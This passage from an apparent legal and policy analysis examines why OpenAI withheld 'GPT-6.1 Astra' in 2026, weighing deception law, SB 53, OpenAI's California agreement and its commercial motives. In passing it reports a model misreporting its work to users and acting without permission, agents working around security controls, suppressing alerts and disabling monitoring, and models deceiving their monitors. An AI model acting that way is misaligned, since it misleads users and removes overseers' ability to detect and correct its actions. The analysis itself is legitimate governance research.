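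### How voluntary statements acquire legal force

The Unfair Competition Law also forbids "fraudulent" business practices, which in California include statements likely to deceive the public, whether or not a law required the company to make them. For example, the state can sue a developer that voluntarily but falsely says it monitors its agents around the clock.

Promises about the future are harder to enforce this way. As with SB 53's ban on misleading statements, a developer can usually drop a promise if it stops claiming to keep it, although the state has a stronger case if the developer never meant to keep it. A statement that the developer "aims" to do something is even harder to prove false. SB 53's duty to follow the framework is easier to enforce, because the state does not have to show that anyone was likely to be misled.

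Voluntary frameworks therefore always had some legal force, because deception law already applied. It may have given companies a reason to keep their public promises, or to make fewer of them. In the notation used earlier, the zero for "no legal duty" means only that no law required a framework or made breaking one a violation. Comparing conduct before and after SB 53 measures what the new law added to any effect deception law already had.

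Florida had used this kind of law against OpenAI before the attack. In June 2026, it brought ten claims against the company, four of them for deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Much of the case concerns harm to children, but Florida also alleges that OpenAI devoted 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety instead of the 20% it had promised, as Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* reports. OpenAI apparently made that promise in 2023, when no framework law existed. Private plaintiffs can use these laws too. A woman sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, and also for negligence and defective design, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

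The Federal Trade Commission has a similar power over unfair and deceptive practices. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards.

The European Commission, by contrast, enforces the AI Act itself. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the tests that led to the Hugging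 Face attack would fall outside a law written for AI, as they fell outside SB 53's reporting rule, and older laws would matter more.

Like SB 53, deception law can discourage companies from making promises. OpenAI could have avoided the deception claim by never describing its safeguards, but that would not have protected it from the public nuisance claim. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, and the state can try to prove one from OpenAI's conduct alone.

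### An agreement that binds only OpenAI

OpenAI also has legal obligations that its competitors do not. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its plan to restructure its for-profit business. They told its board that the company's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce that requirement (MLex, 2025).

OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, after agreeing on terms with both states. Under its agreement with California, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.

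The agreement makes OpenAI a poor subject for a simple before-and-after study of SB 53. It came about two months before the statute took effect, so either could explain a change in OpenAI's conduct in early 2026. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Google can help separate the two, since SB 53 also applies to those companies but the agreement does not. If all three companies changed in the same way, the agreement would be an unlikely explanation. A change would be harder to attribute to SB 53 if only OpenAI made it.

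### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than the previous version on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

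The decision came in the middle of a series of investigations, lawsuits and new safety measures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Florida sues OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face attack |
| Summer | The Federal Trade Commission begins its investigation |
| August 18 | OpenAI describes stronger safeguards for developing its models |
| September 3 | OpenAI publishes the system card for GPT-6 Astra |
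| September | California announces its investigation |
| September 18 | Chatbot subscribers bring an antitrust suit against OpenAI and three other developers |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 30 | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission confirms its subpoenas; news outlets report the European Commission's questions |
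| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |
| November 18 | OpenAI publishes an account of its controls at each stage of development |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the European Commission plans formal investigations |

The antitrust suit created legal pressure in the other direction. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the subscribers allege the companies' leaders in effect agreed to slow down by publicly supporting slower development. A company facing that claim has a reason to present any delay as its own decision, made by its own standards.

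### Testing the explanations

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event. A researcher lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would probably have left, and looks for that evidence. A piece of evidence is useful if it is much more likely under one explanation than another.

Suppose a researcher considers only two explanations for a company's decision to withhold a model, company policy and fear of liability, and thinks they are equally likely. If a company following its policy would cite its own standards 95% of the time, and a company afraid of liability would do so 90% of the time, hearing that reason raises the probability of the policy explanation only from 50% to about 51%. A lawyer's memo urging the company to withhold the model would be much stronger evidence. If researchers would find such a memo 40% of the time when liability was the motive and 5%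 of the time when it wasn't, finding one would raise the probability of the liability explanation from 50% to about 89%. Not finding one after a full search would lower it only to about 39%, because many companies that fear lawsuits would leave no such memo.

These figures are invented, and in practice the motives can operate together. The table shows what we would expect to find for GPT-6.1 Astra if each motive were the main one.

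| | Company policy | Legal exposure | Commercial or reputational concerns | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When test results come in before a launch | After a new legal threat or a warning from lawyers | After bad publicity or complaints, or when a delay would cost little | Shortly before the planned launch, in the month California announced its investigation |
| Stated reason | A standard that the model failed | Company standards, with few damaging admissions | Poor reliability for customers | Deception and acting without permission |
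| Internal use | Restricted if the standard covers it | Restricted at least as tightly as release | May continue, since customers would not see it | Not known for this model |

#### Timing

OpenAI published the system card for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 and had released the model by the end of the month. Weeks later, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra under the same published framework and statutes. The clearest difference was that the newer model had done worse on alignment tests, so the test results were probably the immediate cause of the decision, but they do not explain why OpenAI's leaders acted on them.

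California's investigation could have made those leaders less willing to take risks. The subpoena came two days after OpenAI confirmed its decision, but a company under investigation would expect a subpoena. Still, OpenAI had become more cautious before the state announced anything. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that in August the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run.

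OpenAI said it strengthened its safeguards in August because of the attack and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company has no plans to release it. The August measures are therefore better evidence than the September decision that the published framework affected OpenAI's conduct. Legal pressure could also explain them, however, because the attack had made lawsuits more likely and federal investigators may already have been at work.

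September 28 was a commercially awkward date. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI was to hold DevDay, its developer conference, the next day, and that some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes it less likely that OpenAI announced the decision to impress them. But the launch was only days or weeks away, so the company had to decide at about that time whatever its motive.

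The decision also had a limited commercial effect, mainly a delay of perhaps a month or two. OpenAI kept the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, which preserved most of its investment, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Giving up a whole generation of models would be much stronger evidence that a developer's standards could outweigh its commercial interests.

#### The stated reason

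Jain's explanation fits all three motives. The behavior she described worries safety researchers, but it also makes the product worse. A company that uses an agent to write software doesn't want one that misreports its work or does things it wasn't asked to do. After a summer of news about agents attacking other organizations, another incident could also have badly hurt OpenAI's reputation. A failure that mattered to safety but not to customers would have been easier to interpret.

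Her openness is weak evidence that fear of liability was not the main motive. Lawyers worried about liability might have preferred a vague announcement about delays to an interview about a deceptive model. Seven weeks later, the state accused OpenAI of having developed models that deceived the systems monitoring them. The evidence is weak because disclosing a model's faults can also protect a company from a claim that it hid them.

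It is also unclear which standard the model failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of deception and of obeying restrictions in a chapter on alignment, separate from the chapter on the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra the same way, it may have withheld the model under an internal launch standard that it has not published. The decision would then be evidence of voluntary caution, but not of the published framework's effect.

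OpenAI's legally required framework might have led to the same result. The Frontier Governance Framework lists deception by a model as one source of loss-of-control risk, and it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. SB 53 requires OpenAI to keep that commitment, so if the company judged GPT-6.1 Astra's risks unacceptable, it had a legal duty to withhold the model. But the framework describes most of its loss-of-control risk tiers as exploratory, and they mainly concern a model's capabilities. A model that often misleads its users might not be capable enough to reach a higher tier. Jain's reported explanation was about poor test results and reliability, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI had formally judged the model's risks unacceptable.

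The agreement with California is another possible reason OpenAI withheld the model, because under it the Safety and Security Committee can stop a model that has crossed no threshold. The committee's minutes would show whether it told the company to withhold the model, approved the decision or only heard about it afterward.

#### Internal use

Knowing whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra would help distinguish the company's possible motives for withholding it. If OpenAI was mainly worried about customers, it could have kept using the model internally. If it was worried about California's investigation, it would have had good reason to restrict internal use too, because the state's complaint is largely about what happened during testing, before any release. It would also have had good reason to do so if it believed the model was dangerous.

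Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and when it shipped models to users. This stated aim does not show that anyone stopped using the model. On the same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would be a strict rule for internal work, but OpenAI presented its guidelines as early ones and was still writing a framework to put them into practice.

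In an account of its long-running models that was public by July, OpenAI said that it had paused internal deployment of a new model after the model worked around security controls, and that it had rebuilt the safety system. California had not yet announced its investigation, so OpenAI might restrict a misbehaving model even without one. The pause did not solve the wider problem. In early October, according to Boone's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

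The company's later statements are less useful for this purpose. Two days after the state sued, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal deployment and public release, and the company said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. By then, its lawyers would have had good reason to want such an account on the record. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI must have arranged this before the state sued, but it could have done so because it expected to be sued.

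#### What the company's records could add

The public evidence suggests that OpenAI's immediate reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was an internal standard. None of the laws specified the alignment tests that the model failed, and OpenAI had begun to slow its work before California's investigation. Legal and reputational pressure after the attack probably made the standard harder to ignore, and may even be why OpenAI set it at that level.

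The launch criteria for GPT-6.1 Astra would help settle this. If OpenAI wrote them before July and applied them unchanged, its own policy would deserve most of the credit. If it tightened them after the attack, drafts and emails might show whether safety staff, lawyers or product managers asked for the change. No such records are public, but that is weak evidence that none exist, because OpenAI had disclosed only 27 incidents and acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. California complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the lawsuit continues, the court could order the company to hand over more, but the state would be looking for evidence about the attack and might never ask why OpenAI withheld a later model.
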